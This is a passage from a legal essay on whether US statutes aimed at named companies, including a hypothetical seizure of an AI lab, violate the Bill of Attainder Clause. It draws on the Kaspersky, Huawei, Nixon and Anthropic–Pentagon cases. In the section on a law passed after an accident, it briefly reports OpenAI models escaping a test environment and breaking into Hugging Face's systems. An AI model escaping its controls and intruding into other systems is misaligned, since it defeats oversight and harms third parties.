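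In December 2025 the FCC went further than Congress had required. After an executive branch review found that new foreign-made drones posed a risk, the FCC listed them in general, along with the equipment of the two named companies. A rule that broad is hardly vulnerable as an attainder. Avoiding names can make a law fairer to its main target, but it can also burden companies that nobody suspects of wrongdoing, as this rule did with manufacturers in friendly countries.

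### Why executive action is usually outside the clause

The clause says that no bill of attainder shall be "passed," and *Cummings* defined such a bill as "a legislative act." Judges have therefore generally applied the clause to legislatures, not to presidents or agencies. In 1999 the Fifth Circuit noted that no federal appeals court had yet applied it even to an agency's regulation. Kaspersky invoked the clause only against the statute and challenged the earlier agency directive on other grounds.

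The purpose of the clause supports this reading. The Congressional Research Service's *Bills of Attainder* explains the ban as a way to stop Congress from taking over the power of the courts. Applying a statute to a company is ordinary work for an official, and other rules govern how it is done. The Fifth Amendment may entitle the company to notice and a hearing, and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or goes beyond what the statute allows. Congress, however, can pass a law without giving the company a hearing, which is one reason the attainder clause is needed.

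In 1951, when the Attorney General was publishing a list of supposedly subversive organizations, Justice Black wrote that the framers could hardly have banned attainders by the legislature only to let the executive do the same thing. He was right that a blacklist does as much harm whoever draws it up, but he was writing only for himself, and the Court has not adopted his view.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

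The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, shows why it matters whether a law names a company or lets an agency choose one. American defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those two as well, or he would declare it a "supply chain risk" or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

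Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, calling the people who ran it "Leftwing nut jobs." Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a defense procurement law and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, both of which set general standards without naming anyone.

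Anthropic filed two suits on March 9, because challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit. In California it claimed violations of free speech, due process and the APA, and argued that the President had exceeded his powers, according to A&O Shearman's *DOW and Anthropic showdown continues*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes similar claims in Washington. Neither account mentions a bill of attainder claim, and such a claim would have faced the objection that Congress had not acted against Anthropic.

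Anthropic won *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) in the US District Court for the Northern District of California on August 27. Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was meant to support. The memorandum relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic could secretly access its models after delivery. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticized it in the press.

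Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing before acting, and misused the procurement statute. She rejected only the claim about presidential power and some claims against particular agencies. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose these broader measures. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

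On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, reviewing the designation under the 2018 act, disagreed with much of this. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas and one colleague thought the designation reasonable because a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly during a military operation. They also rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. That request was still pending in mid-November, so this designation still stands, although the other is void. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

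If Congress had enacted the same measures by name, Anthropic would have had a better attainder claim than Kaspersky or Huawei did. Hegseth's order covered contractors' private dealings with no link to military work, and Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance." That motive is closer to the New York senator's promise to punish Con Ed than to Senator Shaheen's worries about antivirus software. The government also undercut its security argument by threatening to force Anthropic to keep supplying the product and by continuing to negotiate for it after the ban. But a judge who accepted Katsas's view of the danger might conclude that the Pentagon, at least in its own purchases, was acting as an ordinary customer rejecting a supplier's terms.

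Anthropic probably lost little by being unable to use the Bill of Attainder Clause. It won in California on evidence that the government had to produce, whereas Kaspersky's challenge never reached the stage where it could demand evidence. Congress may also narrow the Pentagon's power. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defense bill pending in July 2026 would stop officials from designating an American company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms.

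Another bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous AI systems under a general standard. A shutdown order could cost a developer far more than the loss of federal contracts, yet the bill would be safer from an attainder challenge than the bans on Kaspersky and Huawei, because the department, rather than Congress, would decide which systems were dangerous. A developer that received an order would have to argue, as Anthropic did, that officials had misapplied the statute, ignored the evidence or denied it a fair hearing. The developer would have a plausible attainder claim against the statute only if Congress wrote the standard around facts that fitted only one company and that the company could not change, as it did with the tanker.

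## When is taking property a punishment?

The loss of property to the government can be a punishment or an ordinary sale that the owner does not want. The Supreme Court lists "punitive confiscation" among historical punishments. But the Fifth Amendment presupposes that the government may acquire property from unwilling sellers: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court*). When the government formally condemns property, it acknowledges the taking, and usually the only dispute is over the price.

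The Supreme Court has never said exactly what makes a confiscation punitive. Most of the people who won attainder challenges there had lost professions or jobs, not land or goods. The best guide is to compare the confiscations of the American Revolution, which the framers knew well, with modern statutes in which Congress took particular property and paid for it.

### New York's Confiscation Act

New York's Revolutionary constitution banned acts of attainder except for crimes committed before the war ended. The legislature used that exception in 1779 to pass the Confiscation Act. According to Steilen, the act created a new crime of holding property in New York while adhering to the British king. In it, the legislature "convicted and attainted" several prominent loyalists of that crime by name, in the interest of "public justice and safety."

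The people named in the act forfeited all their land and possessions to the state. The legislature also banished them and made returning a felony punishable by death. It set up a special procedure for indicting other loyalists, but the people on the list had no trial. Unlike the targets of the Pennsylvania and Virginia attainders, they could not avoid conviction by surrendering for trial.

Alexander Hamilton attacked the act. He wanted New York to take estates only after "legal process, trial and conviction," and he thought the act's intemperance would damage the country's reputation abroad. Robert Livingston wrote to John Jay that there had never been a "greater compound of folly, avarice, and injustice." Avarice was a fair charge, since confiscation enriched the states and let loyal citizens buy the estates. Pennsylvania's legislature gave the house of Joseph Galloway, a well-known conservative,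 to the president of the state's executive council. In Steilen's view, Jay was probably most upset that New York had invented an offense to take people's land.

### Basil Cooper's bond

Georgia passed a similar act in 1782, and one of its targets took his case to the Supreme Court. Basil Cooper, a former Georgian living in Jamaica, sued Edward Telfair in 1797 to collect on a £1,000 bond from 1774. Telfair replied that he had paid. He also argued that he no longer owed Cooper anything because the legislature had named Cooper in the 1782 act, banished him, and confiscated his estate, along with all debts owed to him. Cooper answered that nobody had tried him for treason. He said the act violated Georgia's 1777 constitution, which separated legislative from judicial power and promised that trial by jury would "remain inviolate for ever."

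In *Cooper v. Telfair* (1800), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Telfair. Justice Bushrod Washington noted that Georgia's constitution provided for treason trials only in the county where the crime was committed, and Cooper had not shown that his alleged treason took place in any county of the state. Justice William Paterson reasoned that the courts could not reach people who had fled to the enemy, so the power to punish them had to belong to the legislature. Justice William Cushing thought every government must have the right to banish an offending citizen and confiscate his property.

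The decision only weakly supports legislative confiscation today. The justices applied Georgia's constitution because the federal clause did not exist in 1782. Telfair's lawyers had stressed that Georgia's constitution did not ban bills of attainder, whereas the US Constitution does. Justice Samuel Chase voted with the others but remarked that "few of the revolutionary acts would stand the rigorous tests now applied."

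Georgia treated debts owed to British subjects differently. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *State of Georgia v. Brailsford* (1794), the state had held those debts under the 1782 act only during the war, and the creditors could collect them once peace came. Cooper, whom the legislature had declared a traitor, permanently lost the debts owed to him. This suggests that the confiscation was part of his sentence, not just a way to keep money from the enemy.

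### The hill beside the battlefield

The closest modern contrast is a statute Congress passed in 1988 to stop a shopping mall. The developer Hazel/Peterson had won county approval in 1986 to build homes and offices beside the Manassas battlefield park in Virginia. In January 1988 it announced that it would add a 1.2-million-square-foot mall on Stuart's Hill, where Robert E. Lee had his headquarters during the Second Battle of Manassas in August 1862. Many local residents felt cheated, according to the National Park Service's *Stonewalling the Mall*, and 75,000 people from across the country signed a petition opposing it.

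Members of Congress first proposed an ordinary purchase. But finding the money might have taken Congress five years, and the company, whose crews were already working around the clock, could have kept building in the meantime. Representative Frank Wolf of Virginia therefore proposed a "legislative taking," in which the government becomes the owner as soon as the law takes effect and settles the price later. Congress had already used this procedure for Redwood National Park in California and Piscataway Park in Maryland. The Senate approved the Manassas taking by 50 to 25. Its supporters attached it to a tax bill to avoid a veto, and President Reagan signed the bill on November 10.

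Congress identified the land by the four roads around it and did not name the owner. The National Park Service's *Battling for Manassas* gives the text of the statute, which gave the United States title and "the right to immediate possession." Congress pledged the government's full faith and credit to pay just compensation, with interest from the day of the taking. The money would come from a permanent fund for court judgments, so the owners did not have to wait for another appropriation. They could negotiate a price or sue for one, and if they did neither within a year, the Secretary of the Interior could ask a court to set it. He could also let the company wind up its work and remove its equipment.

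Estimates of the tract's size vary. Congress wrote "approximately 600 acres," the National Park Service says 558, the developer said 542, and judges have used 550. The government paid $134 million, almost twice the early estimate of $70 million. Til Hazel, who ran the development company, had resolved to make it an "expensive take" if Congress went ahead, and the price included the agreed value of what he had built.

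Hazel's company sued for compensation and settled, and it does not appear to have raised an attainder claim. An attainder claim would have been weak, even though Congress was dealing with a single development that had angered many voters. Congress did not accuse the company of anything, and the company could still build malls elsewhere. The land also mattered for reasons unrelated to its owner. The historian James McPherson told senators that it was as significant as Seminary Ridge at Gettysburg.

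The government refused to pay the county for its 16.05 acres of the tract, five strips that the developer had given it for a road. The government argued that land reserved for a road had no market value. In *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County Virginia v. United States* (1995), the Federal Circuit held that the county owned the strips outright and that the government had to pay for them. But the court awarded the county nothing for the developer's promises to provide such things as tree cover, tennis courts and a ballfield. The county could enforce those promises through its zoning power but could not sell them, so they were not property.

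The parties then disputed the price, with the county asking for $2 million and the government's appraiser valuing the strips at $205,000. A neutral appraiser chose $1.65 a square foot, or $1,153,578. The Federal Circuit accepted that figure in *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia v. United States* (2002), more than 13 years after the taking. An earlier ruling had denied the county $100,000 for road improvements because an owner is entitled to the property's market value, not to the return of its investment. The county also received nothing for an estimated $23 million a year in lost future taxes. "Just compensation" can therefore be much less than the owner's total loss.

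### Eight bankrupt railroads

Congress took over a much larger business under the Regional Rail Reorganization Act of 1973. Penn Central and seven other railroads in the Northeast and Midwest were bankrupt, and Congress feared that trains across the region would stop. It created one body to decide which lines to keep and a new company, the Consolidated Rail Corporation (Conrail), to run them. Conrail began service in April 1976. The bankrupt railroads were to receive mainly Conrail stock and other securities in exchange for their lines, and their creditors feared that these securities would be worth far less than the property.

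The Supreme Court upheld the act in December 1974, in the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases*. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, held that if the securities turned out to be worth too little, the owners could sue the United States for the difference. He also rejected an argument that Congress, by legislating for a single region, had broken the rule that bankruptcy laws must be uniform. His opinion, which he later cited in *Nixon*, did not discuss bills of attainder.

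Reorganizing Penn Central made sense whoever was at fault for its collapse, because the region needed its railways. Many people blamed the managers, but Congress did not have to judge them to keep the trains running.

### What separates the two groups

The most obvious difference is that New York and Georgia convicted the owners of a crime, while Congress convicted nobody when it took the hill or the railways. A declaration of guilt is strong evidence of punishment, but no court has made it a complete test. In the Con Ed case, the Second Circuit did not treat New York's written finding of negligence as enough by itself to make the law a punishment. In 1794, as Steilen notes, James Madison went further and argued that a House resolution condemning particular groups would be a "severe punishment" and a "vote of attainder," but judges have not adopted that view.

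Of the differences, compensation has the best support in precedent, because Brennan relied partly on it in *Nixon*. But the Court has never held that a failure to pay turns a taking into an attainder, and the usual remedy for an unpaid taking is money. The government refused for years to pay for the county's strips of land, and nobody thought it was punishing the county.

Public use distinguishes the two groups less well than one might expect. Georgia confiscated Cooper's property "for the benefit of this state," and a state at war had a use for the money. But any rich man's estate would have served that purpose, whereas only one hill had been Lee's headquarters. A more revealing question is whether the government needed this particular property or mainly wanted this particular owner to lose it. That question is an inference from the cases, though it resembles Brennan's reason for letting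 Congress single out Nixon.

Access to a court is also a limited protection. The owners at Manassas could go to court over the price, but they had no trial on whether the government should have the land, because Congress had already decided that. This is normal in a condemnation and seems fair when Congress has accused the owner of nothing. Cooper, however, needed a trial on whether he had committed treason. In the railroad case, the Court held that the right to sue for a shortfall helped make the act constitutional, but it was applying the Fifth Amendment, not the attainder clause.

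Finally, New York and Georgia banished the owners as well as taking their property, and other New York laws barred loyalists from voting, suing or practicing law. Banishment is on the Supreme Court's list of punishments, and the Court has struck down laws solely because they barred people from an occupation. Hazel's company faced no such restrictions.

### Does full payment settle the matter?

There is a good argument that paying owners in full normally removes the suspicion that a taking is a punishment. A punishment is meant to leave its target worse off, and full payment should prevent that. Eminent domain would also be very hard to use if payment did not normally remove that suspicion.

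But payment can make up only for financial loss. If Congress declared a named man a traitor, imprisoned him and reimbursed his lost wages, it would still have punished him. Payment may not fully cover even the financial loss. The Supreme Court has said, in a passage the Federal Circuit quoted, that just compensation "does not exceed market value fairly determined," and an owner who has refused to sell at the market price presumably thinks the property is worth more. Full payment should therefore defeat a claim based only on the loss of the property, but not one based on something else in the statute.

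New York came close in 1986 to testing whether taking property for less than its value is a punishment. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) had spent more than $4 billion on a nuclear plant at Shoreham that still had no license to operate at full power. The legislature created a public authority that could buy the company or condemn its stock or assets. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York in *Long Island Lighting Co. v. Cuomo* (1987), legislators blamed LILCO's troubles on its "mismanagement, imprudent decisions regarding the Shoreham plant and general inefficiency." They directed that anyone valuing the company's property in a condemnation give "due consideration" to these findings. The law, which the New York State Senate publishes, also required that the compensation be "just to the ratepayers."

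A panel appointed by the governor had warned that the legislature could not limit a court's discretion over just compensation. It reported price estimates ranging from $1.2 billion to $16 billion, depending on the method. The panel also predicted that investors would value LILCO less if they expected the state to stop it from charging customers for an unused plant, which would make a takeover cheaper. The governor signed a law barring such charges on the same day as the takeover law.

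LILCO challenged both laws as bills of attainder and as takings without just compensation. The dispute is more useful as an example than as a precedent. The New York State Comptroller reported in the mid-1990s that no takeover had occurred, and according to the New York State Assembly, LILCO later agreed in principle to sell to the authority. The legislature's findings therefore apparently never determined a price.

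Some of what the legislature wanted was reasonable, because a badly run company with a useless power plant is worth less than a well-run one. But the market price already reflects that. If a court deducted a further sum because the managers had behaved badly, it would count their mistakes twice, and the second deduction would be a fine. A judge would probably order full payment under the Fifth Amendment, as Brennan envisaged for the railroads. An attainder claim would matter more if Congress tried to stop the owner from suing for the difference.

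Suppose Congress took the printing plant of a newspaper that had embarrassed it, paid the owner a fair price, and then left the building empty. Although the owner was compensated, Congress would have used its power to hurt a critic in retaliation. The motivational test covers this in principle, but challengers rarely have the evidence needed to meet it.

Judges are also reluctant to question the motive for a taking when the stated public use is believable. In *Brinkmann v. Town of Southold* (2024), the owners of a Long Island hardware business said the town had taken their land for a park only to stop them from building a store. The Second Circuit ruled against them by two votes to one, holding that when a town takes land for a public use, such as a park, courts do not ask whether it had another motive. The owners relied on the Fifth Amendment rather than the attainder clause, which does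 allow some inquiry into motive.

The court's caution is understandable, because a rule that voided every taking motivated partly by resentment would also void sensible ones. Many opponents of the Manassas mall resented its developer, but the hill was worth preserving whoever owned it. The newspaper's owner would probably do better with a free speech claim, because the government may not seize a building to silence someone, even if it pays for the building.

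Payment helps the government least when a taking is joined to a ban on future work. If Congress bought a company and forbade its owners ever to work in the same industry, the price of the company would not compensate them for losing their occupation. A court would have to examine the ban separately, as the Second Circuit did with the parts of Con Ed's charge, and might strike down the ban but leave the purchase in place.

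Not every such ban would be punitive. People who sell a business often promise not to compete with the buyer for a few years, because otherwise they could take the customers with them. A short, narrow restriction that protected what the government had bought would resemble that promise, especially if the government paid for the restriction. A lifetime ban on a named person would look much more like the exclusions in *Cummings* and *Lovett*, no matter how much Congress had paid for the property.

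## Would a statute seizing a named AI lab be legislative punishment?

A statute seizing a named AI lab would probably not be a bill of attainder if Congress paid the owners a fair price and had a believable reason for choosing that lab. It probably would be one if Congress paid nothing. A law that barred the lab's founders from working in AI would be the easiest to challenge. These predictions are based on cases about other kinds of law.

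### What Congress has proposed

As of early December 2026, no bill in Congress appears to take ownership or control of a named AI developer. The closest is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June. It would make every company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI pay a tax in newly issued shares, which would give the government half of each company. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose directors, who could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments.

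An attainder claim against this bill would be weak because the bill covers an open class of companies. The tax would fall on firms that train large models, run large data centers, supply chips for those centers or build advanced robots. Sanders named OpenAI and Anthropic only in a list of industry leaders who support a public AI wealth fund. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill's constitutionality. Their obvious claim would be that the government may not take half of a company without paying for it.

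The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also names no company. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and propose ways to manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization." It would also make developers give the department, on request, the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

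President Trump has talked about federal stakes in AI firms, but had released no details by July. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* notes that his administration has so far taken stakes in companies such as Intel with their consent. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 against their owners' wishes, and the Supreme Court held that he had acted unlawfully because he had acted without Congress. That precedent would therefore not help a lab seized by statute.

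### Four model statutes

Suppose Congress decides that one American lab's AI is too dangerous to leave in private hands. It might pass one of these laws:

- A custody statute would tell the Department of Energy to take every copy of the lab's model weights for up to a year and test them. A federal court could review the seizure and award compensation.
- A purchase statute would transfer all the lab's shares to the government at a price that a court would set.
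- A confiscation statute would transfer the shares for nothing. In its findings, Congress would declare that the lab had acted recklessly.
- A purchase-and-ban statute would pay for the shares but forbid the lab's founders, by name, to work in AI.

| Statute | Specificity | Historical test | Functional test | Motivational test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | Met | Favors the government, because of *Nixon* | Favors the government if the danger is believable | Depends on the record | Survives |
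| Purchase | Met | Leans toward the government, because it pays | Close if rivals' models are as dangerous | Depends on the record | Probably survives |
| Confiscation | Met | Strongly favors the lab | Strongly favors the lab | Favors the lab, because of the findings | Probably void |
| Purchase and ban | Met for the lab and the founders | Strongly favors the founders on the ban | Favors the founders on the ban | Depends on the record | Ban probably void, purchase probably valid |

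There would be little argument over specificity, because each statute names the lab. The government would probably concede the point, as it did in the Kaspersky and Huawei cases.

The three statutes that transfer shares also target the company's shareholders, who own those shares. An individual shareholder could sue in her own name, and a court could then decide the case without settling whether the clause protects companies. She would still have to prove punishment. That would be easier for a founder with a large stake than for someone who owned a few shares through a pension fund, since Congress is unlikely to have meant to punish pension savers.

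### How a seizure differs from the earlier laws

Kaspersky, Huawei and ByteDance lost their challenges largely because a foreign government might have used their products against Americans. An American lab has to obey American subpoenas and court orders, so Congress can usually find out what the lab is doing and stop it without seizing the lab. The danger would also have to come from the lab's own technology or behavior, and if Congress seized the lab for its behavior, it would be closer to judging guilt.

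Being American helps the lab only moderately. The Bell telephone companies and Exxon's shipping company were also American, and their bill of attainder challenges failed. And if an amateur can learn from a model how to make a biological weapon, the model is dangerous whoever owns it.

Seizing the lab would also stop it from serving its other customers, so the government could not defend the statute as a customer's decision to stop buying a product, as it could with Kaspersky. But that defense has never been essential. The government was not acting as a customer when it forced the sale of TikTok or took Nixon's papers, and it won both cases.

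The severity of the burden is a more serious problem. Kaspersky could still sell its software to private buyers, and ByteDance kept its business in other countries. If the government took all of a lab's shares, the lab would have no independent business left, and if it took the lab's weights, the lab might have nothing to sell for a year.

The government could answer that "the severity of a sanction is not determinative of its character as punishment," a line from the draft registration case that the D.C. Circuit quoted in its Kaspersky decision. The court also said that judges must decide whether Congress wanted the burden for its own sake or needed it to achieve something else. The government can take a farmer's whole farm to build a highway without punishing him. Still, judges weigh the burden against the purpose, so Congress would need a better reason to take a whole company than it needed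 to stop the government from buying Kaspersky's antivirus software.

*Nixon* is the government's best precedent because it upheld government custody of a named person's property for a public purpose. It fits an AI lab less well because Nixon's papers were records of a public office and he did not need them to earn a living. A lab's model weights are a private commercial product, and most of its income may depend on them.

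### Is any lab a class of one?

Under *Nixon*, Congress may single out one target if it differs from the others in a way that matters to a nonpunitive purpose. In late 2026, that would be difficult to show from the ability of a lab's models alone, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the top of the public rankings. Seizing only the leading lab would leave nearly equal models in private hands, and a rival's next release might change the order. Rankings also mostly measure how useful a model is, not how dangerous it is.

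The lab could use the government's own record to argue that it was not unique. By July 2026 the White House had restricted advanced models from both OpenAI and Anthropic over possible security risks, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). In a statement, Senator Bernie Sanders's office accused Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of failing to back up promises to stop or pause if their technology outpaced their safeguards. A court would want to know why Congress had seized only one of the three companies.

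The government would reply that Congress may deal with a problem in stages. In the Kaspersky decision, the D.C. Circuit cited a Supreme Court ruling that a legislature may start with "the phase of the problem which seems most acute." That ruling concerned equal protection, where judges are usually more lenient than under the functional test, but the functional test is not very strict on this point either. BellSouth lost because its telephone lines were more concentrated than GTE's, and Kaspersky lost partly because experts had not warned Congress about any other company. One plausible technical difference might therefore be enough to justify singling out one lab.

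The best evidence that the seizure was not punishment would be that the lab was about to do something irreversible. If it planned to publish its weights online, for example, anyone could copy them, and no later law could get them back. The threat to Nixon's tapes was similar. Proof that foreign spies were inside the lab's network and close to stealing the weights would be nearly as good, although Congress would have to explain why it could not help the lab remove the spies instead.

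Comparative testing could also justify seizing one lab. If government scientists gave every leading model the same tests, and only one could design a new pathogen or reliably escape its controls, Congress would have a reason for seizing its developer that did not depend on blame. That reason would support temporary custody more than permanent ownership, because rivals might catch up within months. Congress could order tests of the other labs in the same act, much as it ordered wider reviews when it acted against Nixon and Kaspersky.

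Some purposes could not justify singling out one lab. If Congress wanted the public to share in the profits of AI, it would have no reason to seize one profitable company and leave its equally profitable rivals alone. Sanders's bill is safer from an attainder claim partly because it is broad.

### Custody of the weights

The custody statute is the easiest to defend. It has court review and a time limit, two of the features that the D.C. Circuit thought would make a burden lighter, and the court upheld the ban on Kaspersky, which had neither. Congress could also promise to return the weights as soon as the lab fixed the problems the tests had found.

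The government's case is also stronger because Congress would be taking dangerous models and leaving the company in its owners' hands. In the Kaspersky decision, the D.C. Circuit cited its 1999 ruling that a ban on making semiautomatic assault weapons was not an attainder against the gun makers. The comparison is limited because the weapons law covered many manufacturers, while this statute would cover only one lab's models. But the government could argue that it was worried about the model and would have done the same if another company had built it.

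The lab's best argument would be that the government didn't need every copy. A tester needs only one, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would obtain one from any large developer under a general rule. If Congress only wanted to test the model, shutting down the lab's service for a year would be an unnecessary burden, and a judge might suspect a punitive motive. If Congress wanted to stop people from using the model until testing ended, it would have to take every copy or order the lab to switch the model off. The legislative record should therefore make clear which goal Congress had.

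A shutdown order would be less drastic than custody, and Congress might prefer it for a lab that was likely to obey. Custody makes more sense if Congress fears that someone will steal the weights or that the lab will run them secretly. The statute would probably survive even if a judge thought a shutdown order would have worked, because Congress may choose among reasonable methods.

The precedent is less reassuring about what would happen after the year ended. Nixon's estate was still arguing over his private material more than twenty years after Congress took it. Each time Congress extended a custody law without new evidence, the law would look less like the one upheld in *Nixon*. Returning the weights also would not restore secrecy, because government employees would still know what they had learned about the model's design.

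### Buying the whole company

The purchase statute would be permanent, so the government would need to explain why custody of the weights was not enough. It could reasonably answer that the weights are only the product of the lab's past work, and that its engineers could train a more dangerous model next year. An owner can decide what the company trains and who may use it, while a regulator can forbid particular acts only after learning that the company is planning them.

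The lab would answer that Congress could instead license all developers, inspect them and shut down models that failed a test. These are real alternatives, and they would also cover the lab's rivals. If those rivals have equally dangerous models, the purchase statute is a close case under the functional test, because a judge might reasonably think that Congress had chosen an extreme measure for one company and done nothing about the others.

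If the government pays for the lab, courts should usually find that the seizure is not punishment. *Nixon* and the Manassas purchase suggest that an owner who receives the full value of her property has not obviously been penalized. Paying the market price for a leading AI lab would also be a very expensive way to punish it, since Congress could harm the company for far less.

ByteDance had more freedom than the lab's owners would have, because it could look for its own buyer and negotiate the terms. But it had no guarantee of a fair price, while the purchase statute would have a court set one. The government could fairly describe both laws as requiring sales, although the lab's sale would be unusual because its owners could sell to only one buyer.

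Congress could weaken its case by interfering with the price. The shares would probably fall in value as soon as investors heard about the bill, so using the price on the day of the transfer would pay the owners too little. The court should instead estimate what the shares would have been worth without the bill. If Congress told the court to deduct something for the lab's bad behavior, as New York seemed to want with LILCO, that deduction might be a punishment even though the rest of the purchase was not.

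### Taking the company without payment

The confiscation statute would combine several of the features that most suggested punishment in the earlier cases. The Supreme Court lists "punitive confiscation" among historical punishments, and New York and Georgia declared loyalists guilty and took their estates. The finding of recklessness would be a harsher accusation than New York's finding that Con Ed had been careless. Congress would have judged the lab's conduct and imposed a penalty for it without a trial.

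The functional test would be just as difficult for the government. If Congress needs to control a dangerous lab, it gets the same control whether or not it pays the shareholders. Refusing to pay saves money, but that reason would apply equally to taking any rich company's property. Refusing to pay therefore resembles the part of Con Ed's charge that the Second Circuit struck down because it served no purpose except punishment.

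The government might argue that a reckless company should pay for the harm it causes, and that taking the shares would make other labs more careful. The Second Circuit accepted both aims in Con Ed's case, but only for costs that the company's negligence had caused. If a lab did $50 million of damage, a law charging it $50 million might be defensible. A law that took the entire company would have to rest on the fear of much greater future harm, which is a reason to take control of the lab but doesn't justify refusing to pay its shareholders.

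Calling the seizure a tax would not help much either. Sanders's tax would apply to every company above a threshold, whereas a 100 percent tax on one named lab would in effect be a confiscation. In *Lovett*, the Court judged a spending law by its effect rather than its form, and it would presumably do the same here.

The statute might survive in two ways. First, if the lab already owed its victims more than it was worth, its shares would be worthless and a fair price for them would be zero, though Congress would still have to let a court decide that. Second, a judge might read the statute as leaving the owners free to sue the government for compensation, as the Supreme Court did when Congress reorganized the railroads. That reading would turn the confiscation into something like a purchase, although the accusation of recklessness would remain. A judge could not read the statute that way if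 Congress had expressly barred the owners from suing.

### A law passed after an accident

Congress would be most likely to seize a lab after something went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Senator Bernie Sanders's office complained that the company took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

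Members of Congress responded by proposing general rules. Within days, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models. Politico reported that it would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from AI, and generally to models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a bill that would bar any "person or entity" from developing or deploying superintelligent AI.

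If Congress seized OpenAI, the company would compare itself to Con Ed, which New York made pay for a past accident. The government would compare it to Kaspersky, whose software Congress banned to prevent future harm. Both comparisons would be partly right. An accident is often the best evidence of a future danger, and Congress should not have to ignore it. In *Hawker*, the Supreme Court similarly let New York treat a doctor's old conviction as evidence of whether patients could trust him.

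A court could ask whether the law would still make sense if the accident had been nobody's fault. Taking custody of the two models that escaped would, because they might escape again. Taking the shares without payment would not, because the justification depends on the owners deserving to lose them. The purchase statute is harder to classify. It guards against future accidents if this one revealed a weakness that only OpenAI had and could not fix, but it responds to the past one if OpenAI had already fixed the problem, or if its rivals' models could have escaped just as easily and OpenAI was merely unlucky.

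A forward-looking law at least gives the judge a purpose to weigh against the burden, though after *Brown*, calling the law "preventive" would not be enough to save it. The law would also be easier to defend if the lab could recover its property by passing a test, whereas Con Ed could do nothing to undo its outage.

### What members of Congress might say

Hostile speeches alone would probably not defeat any of the four statutes. Huawei lost its challenge even though senators had called for its "death penalty". Members of Congress who call a lab dangerous, or say they do not trust it, are usually giving a safety reason, even if they sound angry.

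*The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us* (Hale, 2026), an article on Sanders's plan, takes its headline from his words. The U.S. Senate bill contains a similar finding, that a few "oligarchs have essentially stolen" what artists, scientists and ordinary people created. This accusation of theft probably would not make the tax a bill of attainder, because the tax would apply to so many companies, including some that make chips or robots.

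The same finding would be much more damaging in a statute about one lab. A judge can dismiss a speech as one senator's opinion, but Congress votes on the text of a law. The government might argue that returning property to the people who lost it is restitution, not punishment. But that argument assumes the lab stole the work, which is a question for a court. The mention of "oligarchs" would also make the law sound more like an attack on the owners than a plan to repay the artists.

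For the custody and purchase statutes, the legislative record could change the result mainly where the other evidence was weak. If the lab's models were no more dangerous than its rivals', a sponsor's promise to make an example of the lab would explain why Congress had singled it out. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how this could happen, because a judge found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company after it refused their contract terms. If Congress had then bought Anthropic at a fair price, the seizure would have looked less punitive, but the suspicion of revenge would have remained.

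### The founders

The founders would have a much stronger claim than the lab. They are individuals, so the clause clearly protects them, and a ban on their work closely resembles the laws in *Lovett* and *Brown*. The Supreme Court has described the laws in its employment cases as "barring designated individuals or groups from participation in specified employments or vocations," a passage the D.C. Circuit has quoted, and a ban on the founders' work fits that description almost exactly.

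A statute that seized a named AI lab and barred its founders from AI work would in some ways be harsher than the earlier laws. Lovett lost his federal pay but could still work for anyone else, whereas the founders could not do AI work for any employer. A union officer could escape the law in *Brown* by leaving the Communist Party and waiting five years, but the founders, like the former Confederates, could not change the past that disqualified them.

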